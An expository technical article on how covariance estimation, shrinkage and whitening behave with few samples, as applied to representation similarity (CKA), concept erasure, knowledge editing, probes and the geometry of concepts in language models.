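In recordings from monkeys, Chun and colleagues compared separate sets of electrodes within one brain region, where the true CKA should be 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both much too low, but an estimator that also averages over distinct neurons came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Using this estimator sometimes reversed a conclusion. Debiased CKA suggested that V1, an early visual area, represents different object categories differently, but the new estimator gave values near 1, which showed little sign of a difference.

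For a language model, this matters mainly if a researcher keeps only some of a layer's coordinates, for example to save memory.

### Comparing layers and models

When layers are measured with the same number of inputs, their order by participation ratio (PR) is usually preserved, because the naive estimate rises with the true value. But the differences shrink. With 48 inputs, layers with true PRs of 50 and 200 have estimated PRs of 24 and 38. The order can also change if activation lengths are much more uneven in one layer than in another. Suppose a layer has a true PR of 150, and a tenth of its activations are three times as long as the rest. With 483 inputs, its estimated PR would be about 79, while a layer with a true PR of 100 and activations of equal length would have an estimate of 81. This could happen in practice because massive activations appear mainly in intermediate layers.

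Absolute values and comparisons at unequal n are much less reliable. If a researcher had 48 sentences in Kazakh and 483 in English, and both languages had a true PR of 100, English would appear to use two and a half times as many dimensions as Kazakh.

Ordinary CKA scores may not be comparable even at equal n, because the chance level also depends on the participation ratios, which tend to be higher in wider models. This affected evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal by Huh and colleagues (2024) that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even between image and text models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 model pairs. With an image model of width 1,024, the noise formula gives a chance level of 0.50 for a language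 model of width 1,024 and 0.67 for one of width 8,192. CKA could therefore rise with model size even if the representations did not become more alike.

The original analysis also reported the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and took the maximum over layer pairs each time. They then rescaled each score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, and set scores below τ to zero.

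The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width, and its correlation with the ranking stayed near 0.85. The models seem to be converging on which inputs are close together, but the evidence that their overall geometry converges is much weaker. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since used the same calibration, including the maximum over layers.

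Large samples can make debiasing CKA unnecessary. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared corresponding layers of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters, on 16,000 tokens. Ordinary and debiased CKA both averaged 0.898, and debiased CKA fell to 0.057 when the smaller model had random weights.

The debiased formula drops only the pairs of a token with itself, so it still includes correlated pairs of tokens from the same document. If the conclusion is about texts in general, a stricter estimate would average only over pairs of tokens from different documents.

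## How does shrinkage repair a covariance estimate, and what can it not repair?

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variances and no correlations. S is correct on average but can be badly wrong in any one sample. The simpler matrix is biased but barely changes from sample to sample. The weighted average can be more accurate than either matrix alone.

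### Trading variance for bias

The standard version comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*:

Ĉ = (1 − α)S + αμI, with μ = tr(S)/d.

Here I is the identity matrix, μ is the average variance per coordinate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of shrinkage. Let V be the expected squared error of S, summed over all its entries, and let B be the squared distance between μI and the true covariance C. Because the errors of S average to zero, the expected squared error of the mixture is

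(1 − α)²V + α²B.

The error is smallest at α = V/(V + B), where it is a fraction α lower than that of S alone. A noisier S should therefore be shrunk more, and shrinking it reduces the error by a larger fraction.

Shrinkage moves every eigenvalue λ to (1 − α)λ + αμ, which pulls large eigenvalues down toward μ and small ones up toward it. Eigenvalues of zero become αμ, so the matrix has an inverse even with fewer samples than coordinates. For pure noise with equal variance in every direction, B is zero and the best α is 1, which removes the Marchenko-Pastur spread by making all the eigenvalues equal.

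For normal data, the best α depends mainly on the participation ratio of the true covariance, PR. A formula in Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, simplifies to approximately

α = (1 + PR) / (n + 1 + (1 − n/d)PR).

With 1,000 activations of width 4,096, this gives 0.09 for a PR of 100 and 0.57 for a PR of 1,000, so a fixed α can be far from the best one. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes α at 0.1 by default when comparing behaviours inside language models, but it uses a small number of coordinates, where the choice matters less.

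### Computing α from the data

Since C is unknown, researchers have to estimate α. Ledoit and Wolf estimate the error of S from how much the individual matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ vary around their average, which is S itself:

α = Σᵢ ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − S‖² / (n²[tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d]).

The activations xᵢ are centred, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

The five centred toy activations were (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). This formula divides by n rather than n − 1, so S has rows (4, 3.2) and (3.2, 4), with eigenvalues 7.2 and 0.8. The sum in the numerator is 393.6 and the denominator is 25 × 20.48 = 512, so α is 0.77. The shrunken eigenvalues are 4.74 and 3.26. With only five samples, the formula attributes most of the apparent elongation to noise.

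The formula can fail when n is very small. With a single activation, x₁x₁ᵀ is identical to S, so the numerator is zero and there is no shrinkage at all. Chen and colleagues developed oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS) for such cases. They started from the best α for normal data, which depends on C, inserted an estimate of C, and repeated the calculation with each improved estimate. The repetitions converge to

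α = [(1 − 2/d)tr(S²) + (tr S)²] / ((n + 1 − 2/d)[tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d]),

again capped at 1. This gives 0.63 for the toy data and 1 for a single activation. In their simulations, OAS was more accurate than the Ledoit-Wolf estimator for small samples, but the data really were normal and independent.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, which makes the computed α too small. If we copy each toy activation once, S stays the same, but the Ledoit-Wolf α falls from 0.77 to 0.38 because the formula counts the copies as independent samples. The earlier example had 100 documents with 200 tokens each, a correlation of 0.1 between tokens from the same document, and a true covariance equal to the identity. The best α there is 1, but the formula gives about 1/(1 + 199 × 0.1²), or 0.33. Shrinkage would then reduce the eigenvalues of the 100 false components only from 4.0–6.7 to 3.0–4.8.

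A simple correction is to average xxᵀ within each document and treat each average as one sample, so n becomes the number of documents. On the copied toy data, this restores α to 0.77.

### Ridge, the diagonal target and nonlinear shrinkage

Ridge regularisation adds a constant κ to every eigenvalue of S, giving S + κI. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as linear shrinkage with κ = αμ/(1 − α). The scale does not affect the direction that LDA finds, so for LDA the two methods differ only in how the researcher chooses κ or α.

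Another option is to shrink towards the diagonal of S, which keeps each coordinate's variance and reduces only the covariances between coordinates. The relative error of a single variance does not grow with the width, so the diagonal is usually much more reliable than the rest of the matrix. Using the diagonal alone discards every correlation, including the real ones.

Linear shrinkage applies one α to all eigenvalues, which works poorly when a few directions have much larger variance than the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 activations of width 4,096, with a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along all others, S has a total squared error of about 16,855 and the identity target has an error of 81, so the best α is 0.995.

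| Estimate | Variance along the first sample component | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 14.6 | 16,855 |
| Linear shrinkage | 1.07 | 81 |
| Ideal nonlinear shrinkage | 6.9 | 47 |

Linear shrinkage removes more than 99% of the error, but it nearly erases the only real structure in the data. A researcher who looked only at the shrunken eigenvalues would probably conclude that the layer had no important directions.

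Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts each eigenvalue separately. The ideal value for the ith sample eigenvector vᵢ is the true variance along it, vᵢᵀCvᵢ. This is an average of the true eigenvalues, weighted by the squared cosines between vᵢ and the true eigenvectors. *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (2024) studies these squared cosines for that reason. They are unknown in practice, but random-matrix theory makes it possible to estimate the ideal values from the sample eigenvalues alone. When n exceeds d, the analytical formula that Ledoit and Wolf published in 2020 replaces each λ with

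λ / [(πγλf(λ))² + (1 − γ − πγλH(λ))²],

where f is the density of the sample eigenvalues and H(λ) = (1/π)∫ f(t)/(t − λ) dt. H is positive when most of the nearby eigenvalues are larger than λ and negative when most are smaller, so the formula pulls each eigenvalue towards its neighbours. For pure noise of variance 1, it turns every eigenvalue into exactly 1.

Nonlinear shrinkage doesn't always improve much on linear shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, note that linear shrinkage captures most of the possible improvement when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. This is true of the total error in the table, though not of the first component. Thornton (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation*, combined nonlinear shrinkage with a target based on symmetries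 in the data. This helped slightly on some financial data but did considerable harm on image patches with few samples.

### Errors that remain

With an identity target, linear and nonlinear shrinkage keep the eigenvectors of S. In the example above, the first principal component is still 36 degrees from the true direction after shrinkage. Linear shrinkage also keeps the components in the same order, so a plot of the first two components looks the same. It can't make a false component disappear or reveal a direction that PCA missed. A diagonal target changes the eigenvectors, but only by pulling them towards the coordinate axes.

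The best shrunken eigenvalues therefore have to account for errors in the estimated eigenvectors. Ledoit and Wolf point out that these eigenvalues are even less spread out than the true ones. They say statisticians should avoid very large or very small values "because they know that they have the wrong eigenvectors".

The standard formulas also minimise squared error in the covariance. LDA and whitening invert the covariance, so they need the error in each direction to be small relative to the variance in that direction.

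A single coordinate with very high variance makes this mismatch much worse. Suppose we have 240 independent normal samples of 3,584 uncorrelated coordinates, where one coordinate holds 59% of the variance, as in Qwen2.5-7B, and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 2.9, and the best α for squared error is only 0.016. Most directions have a sample variance of zero, which shrinkage raises to αμ. This is only about 4% of their true variance, so the estimated inverse covariance is about 26 times too large along those directions. If we first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the spectrum becomes flat, α rises to about 1 and the problem disappears.

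Researchers can also choose a method or an α that suits the inverse better. Ledoit and Wolf (2018), in *Optimal estimation of a large-dimensional covariance matrix under Stein's loss*, derived nonlinear shrinkage for a loss that compares the error in each direction with the true variance there. Ledoit and Wolf, in *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, shrink the inverse eigenvalues instead of the eigenvalues. In one version of Thornton's method, α is chosen by testing on held-out data. This means minimising

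log det Ĉ + tr(Ĉ⁻¹S′),

where S′ is the covariance of the held-out data. If Ĉ has a variance close to zero in some direction where the new data vary, the second term becomes very large. For activations, the held-out part should consist of whole documents.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect some property, such as gender. Researchers use it to reduce bias and to test whether a model relies on the property. The method in *LEACE* (2023) whitens the activations, removes the directions that correlate with the property, and reverses the whitening. For a property with two classes, this is the same as

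x′ = x − Δ · (w·(x − m)) / (w·Δ), with Δ = m₁ − m₀ and w = S⁻¹Δ.

The method subtracts a multiple of the difference of means, and the LDA direction w determines how much. *LEACE* proves that, with the true means and covariance, no other linear edit that hides the property from linear classifiers changes the activations less on average. In the toy example of ten true and false statements, the average squared change is 5.44, compared with 8 if we instead removed the component along the difference of means.

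The edit makes the two sample means equal for any w that is not orthogonal to Δ, so an inaccurate covariance only makes it change the activations more than necessary. Shrinkage can limit this excess change, and at α = 1 the method removes just the component along Δ. But shrinkage does not correct errors in Δ. If the sample means are inaccurate, some of the true difference between the means remains, and a classifier trained on enough new data could find it.

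The software for the method applies shrinkage. A developer, norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, first posted a version for normal data from Chen and colleagues. The posted code squared each entry of S separately, where the formula needs the matrix product of S with itself, so it ignored correlations between coordinates when computing α. If all coordinates had the same variance, it would have set α to 1 however strongly they were correlated. The developer soon switched to a formula that does not assume normal data and computes the squares correctly:

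α = [(tr S)²/n] / [tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d].

The sample count n appears directly in this formula, so counting dependent tokens as separate samples again makes α too small.

### Knowledge editing

ROME and MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, change individual facts in a language model without retraining it. They treat one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table that turns a key vector k, such as the activation for "The capital of Malaysia is", into a value vector that helps produce the answer. As *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes it, ROME makes the key k* produce a new value v* by setting

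Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys. Of all the edits that give k* its new value, this one changes the outputs for other keys the least on average. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports that ROME estimates C from 100,000 random samples of Wikipedia text.

MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, originally used about 44 million key vectors for each edited layer. Collecting them took 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The covariance of the keys has an inverse only if there are about as many independent vectors as coordinates in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested small multiples of this minimum on a standard set of counterfactual edits to see how many vectors are needed.

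Random-matrix theory predicts that, for independent normal keys, replacing C with S multiplies the average squared disturbance to other outputs by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the key width divided by the number of vectors. Using fewer vectors therefore increases the disturbance. The table compares this factor with the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged after a single ROME edit.

| Vectors, as a multiple of key width | Predicted disturbance | Facts unchanged, GPT-J | Facts unchanged, Llama-2-7B |
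|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unbounded | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 75.2% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 76.6% | 56.7% |
| 44 million vectors | 1.00 | 77.6% | 59.0% |

The theory fits GPT-J well. Most of the loss is gone at twice the minimum number of vectors, and little remains at ten times the minimum. For single MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the overall score, which combines the success of the edit with its effects on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, was 50.4 at the minimum, 85.5 at twice the minimum and 86.3 with all 44 million vectors.

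Llama-2 needed more data. At twice the minimum, 99.8% of its single ROME edits succeeded, but the edits protected neighbouring facts no better than at the minimum. Checking only whether an edit worked would therefore miss the damage from a poor covariance estimate. For small batches of MEMIT edits, the matrix sometimes had no inverse even with more vectors than coordinates. Gupta and colleagues suspect the vectors were highly correlated, and they solved the problem by adding a small regularisation term.

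They recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the original 44 million. The recommendation is convincing for one-off edits and single batches, but they did not test long sequences of edits or the model's general abilities after editing.

### A comparison in a harmful-prompt detector

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) introduces HERALD, which detects harmful prompts from a model's activations. In each layer, HERALD uses LDA to find a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts, then measures the activation at the prompt's last token along that direction. A small classifier then uses seven summary statistics of how this measurement changes from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt compared four ways of inverting LDA's within-class covariance, using F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts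 that were harmful.

| Covariance used | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, no regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

On Llama-8B, the unregularised inverse did worse than random directions, which scored 77.2, so some regularisation is clearly essential. The choice of method mattered much less. With all the data, Ledoit-Wolf beat the fixed ridge by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as statistically significant. The difference of means without any covariance scored 85.8 on Llama-8B, so estimating the covariance gained only half a point.

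In Mohammad and Bayazıt's table, the fixed ridge beats Ledoit-Wolf by 2.1 points with 100 examples, although they write that Ledoit-Wolf has a particular advantage at that sample size. For LDA, the two methods differ only in the amount of shrinkage, so the Ledoit-Wolf formula evidently gave a worse amount for this task. This can easily happen because the formula minimises error in the covariance, not in the classification. With so few examples, it would be safer to try several amounts and compare them on separate prompts.

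Sampling noise alone probably does not explain why the unregularised version did so badly with all the data. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the result to having far fewer examples than coordinates, but their full training set must have more than 10,000 examples, because they report results on a subset of that size. If those examples were independent, the covariance at a width of 4,096 would have an inverse, and noise should weaken the LDA direction without making it worse than a random one. Near-duplicate prompts or rounding errors in very small eigenvalues could have caused the rest of the loss, and regularisation would have hidden either problem.

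## What does whitening do when samples are few?

If a researcher estimates a whitening transform from n activations, and n is no larger than the width d, the transform makes those activations perpendicular to each other and equally long, however similar they were before.

### Why whitened samples become orthogonal

Let X be the matrix with one activation per row, not centred. The second-moment matrix is M = XᵀX/n, and the whitened activations are the rows of Z = X(M†)^(1/2). The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. The dot products between whitened activations are then

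ZZᵀ = X M† Xᵀ = n · X(XᵀX)†Xᵀ.

The matrix X(XᵀX)†Xᵀ projects any list of n numbers onto the lists that weighted sums of X's columns can produce. If the n activations are linearly independent, weighted sums can produce every list, which is also why canonical correlation finds perfect matches. The projection then changes nothing, so it is the identity matrix, and

ZZᵀ = nI.

Every whitened activation has length √n, and every pair has a dot product of zero.

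The vectors (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) each have squared length 6, and each pair has dot product 5, so the pairwise cosines are 0.83. Their uncentered second-moment matrix M has 2 on its diagonal and 5/3 elsewhere, and M^(−1/2) is √3 times a matrix with 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere. Multiplying the three vectors by M^(−1/2) gives (√3, 0, 0), (0, √3, 0) and (0, 0, √3). Whitening can make even near-duplicates orthogonal. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) have a cosine of 0.99995, but whitening them together with (0, 0, 1) reduces it to exactly zero.

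Centring the data and whitening with the covariance S gives every pair of vectors a cosine of −1/(n − 1) rather than 0, because the centred vectors add up to zero and so can't all be orthogonal. For three vectors the cosine is −0.5, so whitening turns any triangle into an equilateral one. For 1,000 activations it is about −0.001.

A small ridge κ does not prevent this. In the uncentred example, κ = 0.001 gives a cosine of about 0.001, and κ = 1 gives 0.44. The ridge's effect depends on how large κ is compared with the non-zero eigenvalues.

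### Why the errors peak near n = d

Because whitening divides by √λ, underestimating an eigenvalue distorts the result more than overestimating it. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and n is 1.1 times d. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues run from about 0.0022 to 3.8. Whitening should leave new activations unchanged, but it shrinks them by about half along the top sample eigenvector and stretches them about 21-fold along the bottom one.

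The amplification is worst when the number of samples n is close to the number of coordinates d, because the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are then closest to zero. These eigenvalues move up towards 1 as n grows well beyond d. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is also well above zero when n is far below d, and the pseudo-inverse drops the directions with no sample variance.

For normal noise with a known mean of zero, whitening with the true covariance gives a new activation an expected squared length of d. With a covariance estimated from n samples, the expected squared length is n²/(d − n − 1) if n is below d − 1, and nd/(n − d − 1) if n is above d + 1. The table gives the values for a width of d = 4,096.

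| Samples n | Mean squared length, samples used to whiten | Mean squared length, new activations |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 240 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 323 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 168,000 |
| 4,200 | 4,096 | 167,000 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,194 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 4,551 |

For n above d, these values hold for any true covariance.

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem at the top of the table. Their method for fine-tuning language models compares four sampled continuations of a text with the real one, using vectors with thousands of coordinates. They whiten with the four samples, which removes most of the real continuation's vector because it lies outside the samples' span. This weakened the training signal, so they rescaled the whitened vectors to length 1 when comparing the samples with the real text, which restores the length but not the lost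 directions.

A small ridge keeps the directions with no sample variance and gives them the largest weight, whereas a pseudo-inverse drops them. This matters for whitened cosines, which *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) used to compare a "reasoning" direction with a "safety" direction in models of width 2,048 and 3,584. Suppose a researcher had only 1,000 activations at a width of 2,048 and used a ridge of 0.001. At least 1,048 directions would have no sample variance, and each would be treated as if its variance were 0.001. Unless the reasoning and safety directions lay almost entirely within the span of the activations, their cosine could mainly reflect these directions, for which the covariance estimate has no data.

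### Whitening before training a network

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that whitening can stop a network from generalising at all. The proof covers networks trained by gradient descent that have a fully connected first layer with isotropic initial weights. The later layers can have any form.

Let W be the first layer's weights and gⱼ the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output for training example j. One step with learning rate η changes W by −η Σⱼ gⱼxⱼᵀ. The layer's output for any example x therefore changes by

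−η Σⱼ gⱼ (xⱼ · x).

The inputs affect training only through the dot products between examples. The distribution of the network's random starting outputs also depends only on these dot products, because rotating all the inputs together does not change it. So the table of dot products contains everything the network can learn about the inputs.

If a researcher whitens the training and test examples together, and there are no more examples than input coordinates, the matrix of dot products between examples becomes a multiple of the identity matrix. Every test example is then orthogonal to every training example, so training never changes the first layer's output for test examples, and the predictions for them can't be better than chance.

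Whitening with the training examples alone is less destructive. The training examples still become orthogonal, so the later layers learn nothing from how the inputs are arranged. But a test example can have different dot products with different training examples, so the network can interpolate between the training examples.

Some information is lost even when n exceeds d. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything in the inputs that can affect the predictions. Without whitening it is at most nd − d(d − 1)/2, and after whitening all the data it is (n − d)d. At d = 512, whitening reduces the count by about 83% if n is 1.1 times d, and by 11% if n is five times d. (These numbers need not all be equally useful.)

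The experiments agreed with the theory. Wadia and colleagues trained linear models and three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and three-layer networks on MNIST (handwritten digits). After joint whitening, the models performed at chance when the dataset had fewer examples than input dimensions. Models trained on data whitened using only the training set did better, but still worse than models trained on the original data. For three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of 20% remained even with about ten times as many examples as input dimensions. A convolutional network also did worse with whitened data, although it does not meet the proof's conditions.

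In one test with 512 input coordinates, most of the harm came from whitening itself rather than from poor covariance estimates. Wadia and colleagues computed the whitening from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, regardless of how many they used for training, and this helped only slightly.

When a linear model is trained by gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ covers a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to its final value by time t. For the toy activations with eigenvalues 9 and 1, these fractions are 89% and 22% at t = 0.25. If the large direction carries signal and the small one mostly noise, stopping early keeps most of the signal and avoids fitting much of the noise. After whitening, the model learns both directions at the same speed, so early stopping no longer separates signal from noise.

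When samples outnumber dimensions (n > d), a linear model trained to convergence makes the same predictions with or without whitening. Whitening therefore changes the predictions only when training stops early or includes a penalty on the weights. Most published probes use such a penalty.

### Whitening before fitting a probe

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a watery background in photographs of waterbirds. They argue that ordinary probes tend to rely on such cues when the cues have high variance.

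Their argument starts from the maximum-margin classifier. If a linear rule can separate the two classes, this classifier uses the shortest weight vector w that satisfies yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example, where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and the data are centred. Logistic regression approaches the same direction as its penalty goes to zero. Now let vₖ be the weight on the kth principal component after rescaling that component to variance 1. The squared length becomes

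‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ,

so the same reliance on a component costs 100 times less if its variance is 100 times larger. For example, if a genuine feature takes the values ±1 and a background feature takes the values ±5, reaching a margin of 1 costs 1 with the first alone and 0.04 with the second alone. The usual penalty on squared weights creates the same preference. Whitening replaces the cost with Σₖ vₖ², which ignores the original variances.

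Holstege and colleagues tested this on simulated data with n = 1,000. The genuine feature was the label plus a little noise. The spurious feature was five times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of the test examples. They also added q coordinates of pure noise. As q grew, the ordinary probe relied on the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. With whitening based on nonlinear shrinkage, the probe was almost perfect when q was below n and still far better than the ordinary probe when q was larger.

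Plain whitening, without shrinkage, performed poorly when q was close to n. Their Theorem 1 explains why. If q and n grow with a fixed ratio ψ = q/n above 1, the squared length of the weights on the noise coordinates is proportional to

ψ/(ψ − 1).

This factor is 2 at ψ = 2, 11 at ψ = 1.1 and 101 at ψ = 1.01. With the simulation's settings, the theorem gives a weight of about 0.97 on the genuine feature, and the spurious feature moves the score by about 0.02. The noise coordinates add random variation to a new example's score, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at ψ = 2, 0.31 at ψ = 1.1 and 0.99 at ψ = 1.01. In the last case the noise is about as large as the signal, even though the spurious feature has almost no effect on the score.

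The orthogonality of whitened samples also makes the result of plain whitening easy to describe. When the centred training examples are all equally long and equally far apart, no example is harder to separate than another. With equal class sizes, the maximum-margin classifier therefore gives them all equal weight, and every example lands exactly on the margin. In the original coordinates this gives

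w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)†y,

where X now holds the centred activations and y the labels. This is also the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly by least squares on the unwhitened activations. So with fewer samples than coordinates, a researcher could get the same probe by skipping the whitening and replacing logistic regression with least squares.

### Birds, hair colour and negation

Holstege and colleagues then measured worst-group accuracy on three standard tests. This is the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious cue where it does worst. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy there by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA,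 where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the cue is a negation word.

Nonlinear shrinkage was slightly better on average than plain whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not significantly. This is only weak evidence against shrinkage, because neither dataset is near the dangerous ratio. The image network's activations are 2,048 wide, so the aspect ratio γ is 0.43 for Waterbirds and 0.013 for CelebA.

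Deep Feature Reweighting is a more demanding case because it fits probes on small samples with equal numbers from each group. The smallest Waterbirds group in the validation data has 13 images, so each sample has at most 52 images for 2,048 coordinates. Whitening still improved worst-group accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts the largest errors when the sample size n is near the number of coordinates d, rather than far below it. However, averaging ten such probes must also have reduced the noise.

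### When variance is worth keeping

The two sets of results are compatible. Whitening discards the information about which directions vary most, which hurts if those directions carry the signal and helps if they carry a misleading cue. Wadia and colleagues tested on data from the same source as the training set, where a preference for high-variance directions was useful. Holstege and colleagues measured performance in groups where the cue was misleading. After whitening, their probes relied on lower-variance directions in all three tests. This didn't improve accuracy on MultiNLI, where a negation word may not be a high-variance feature and can be informative.

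*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with more coordinates (d) than samples (n). It compares ordinary gradient descent with a version that rescales each step by the inverse of the true covariance, which amounts to whitening. Rescaling does better when the labels are noisy or the signal lies in low-variance directions, while ordinary gradient descent does better when the labels are clean and the signal is spread evenly or lies in high-variance directions. Label noise of variance σ² adds at least σ²/(γ − 1) to the test error of either method, where γ = d/n, so even perfect knowledge of the covariance does not remove the peak in error near n = d. Rescaling also helps only if it uses the true covariance or a good estimate from additional data. Using the sample covariance of the training data gives the same final fit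 as not rescaling.

A similar trade-off appears in *Muon*, a training algorithm that learns strong and weak features at equal speed. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the correct label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. Ordinary gradient descent did better than Muon when the training pixel was faint, because it learned the digit first, but worse when the pixel was bright.

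Interpretability researchers also whiten activations before training sparse autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt did this for two language models in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025). With one common type of autoencoder, the accuracy of single-feature probes rose from 0.757 to 0.812, while the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.813 to 0.772. They suggest that the autoencoder may use some of its capacity on noise, since whitening gives all directions equal importance.

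Estimating a covariance requires no labels, so a researcher with 500 labelled examples can estimate it from 50,000 unlabelled activations from other documents and use it for whitening. This avoids both the automatic orthogonality and the extreme amplification near n = d. To test whether discarding the variances helps, the researcher can fit the probe with and without whitening and compare the two on examples where the suspected cue and the label disagree.

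## Is the reported geometry of concepts a product of whitening and high dimension?

A well-known theory of how language models represent concepts also relies on whitening. In this theory, independent concepts such as gender and language are perpendicular after whitening. The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to "animal", and categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Critics produced similar pictures with meaningless categories and with an untrained network. Much, but not all, of the geometry follows from high dimension and nested word lists.

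### The causal inner product

A language model turns a text x into a final vector h(x), and each token y in its vocabulary has an output vector u(y), called its unembedding. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h(x)·u(y)). If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A, and every h(x) by the inverse of Aᵀ, all the probabilities stay the same but the angles between unembeddings can change. We therefore can't determine from the model's output probabilities alone which concepts are perpendicular.

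Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, added a requirement: concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular directions. They also assumed that such concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leaves a whole family of inner products. They had no principle for choosing among them and used the simplest,

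⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀC⁻¹w,

where C is the covariance of the unembeddings. This is the causal inner product, and it equals the ordinary dot product after whitening. C is not a small-sample estimate here, because Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are the entire population.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2-7B, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender. A concept's direction was the average difference between the vectors of the two words in each pair. For each pair in turn, the paper estimated the direction from the other pairs and projected the left-out pair's difference onto it. The left-out pairs aligned with the concept's direction much more closely than 100,000 random word pairs did, for every concept except the relation between things and their parts.

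High dimension alone can't explain this result, because each pair was left out when estimating the direction it was tested on. But repeated words could explain some of it. The 21 pairs of things and colours, such as "ant" and "black", probably reuse some colours, and the difference vectors of two pairs that share a colour would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the word vectors were random.

Most concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but so are most random vectors. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d small products that average zero, and its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.022 at 2,048. In Llama 2, most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular even without whitening, although whitening removed some overlaps, such as those between word frequency and other concepts.

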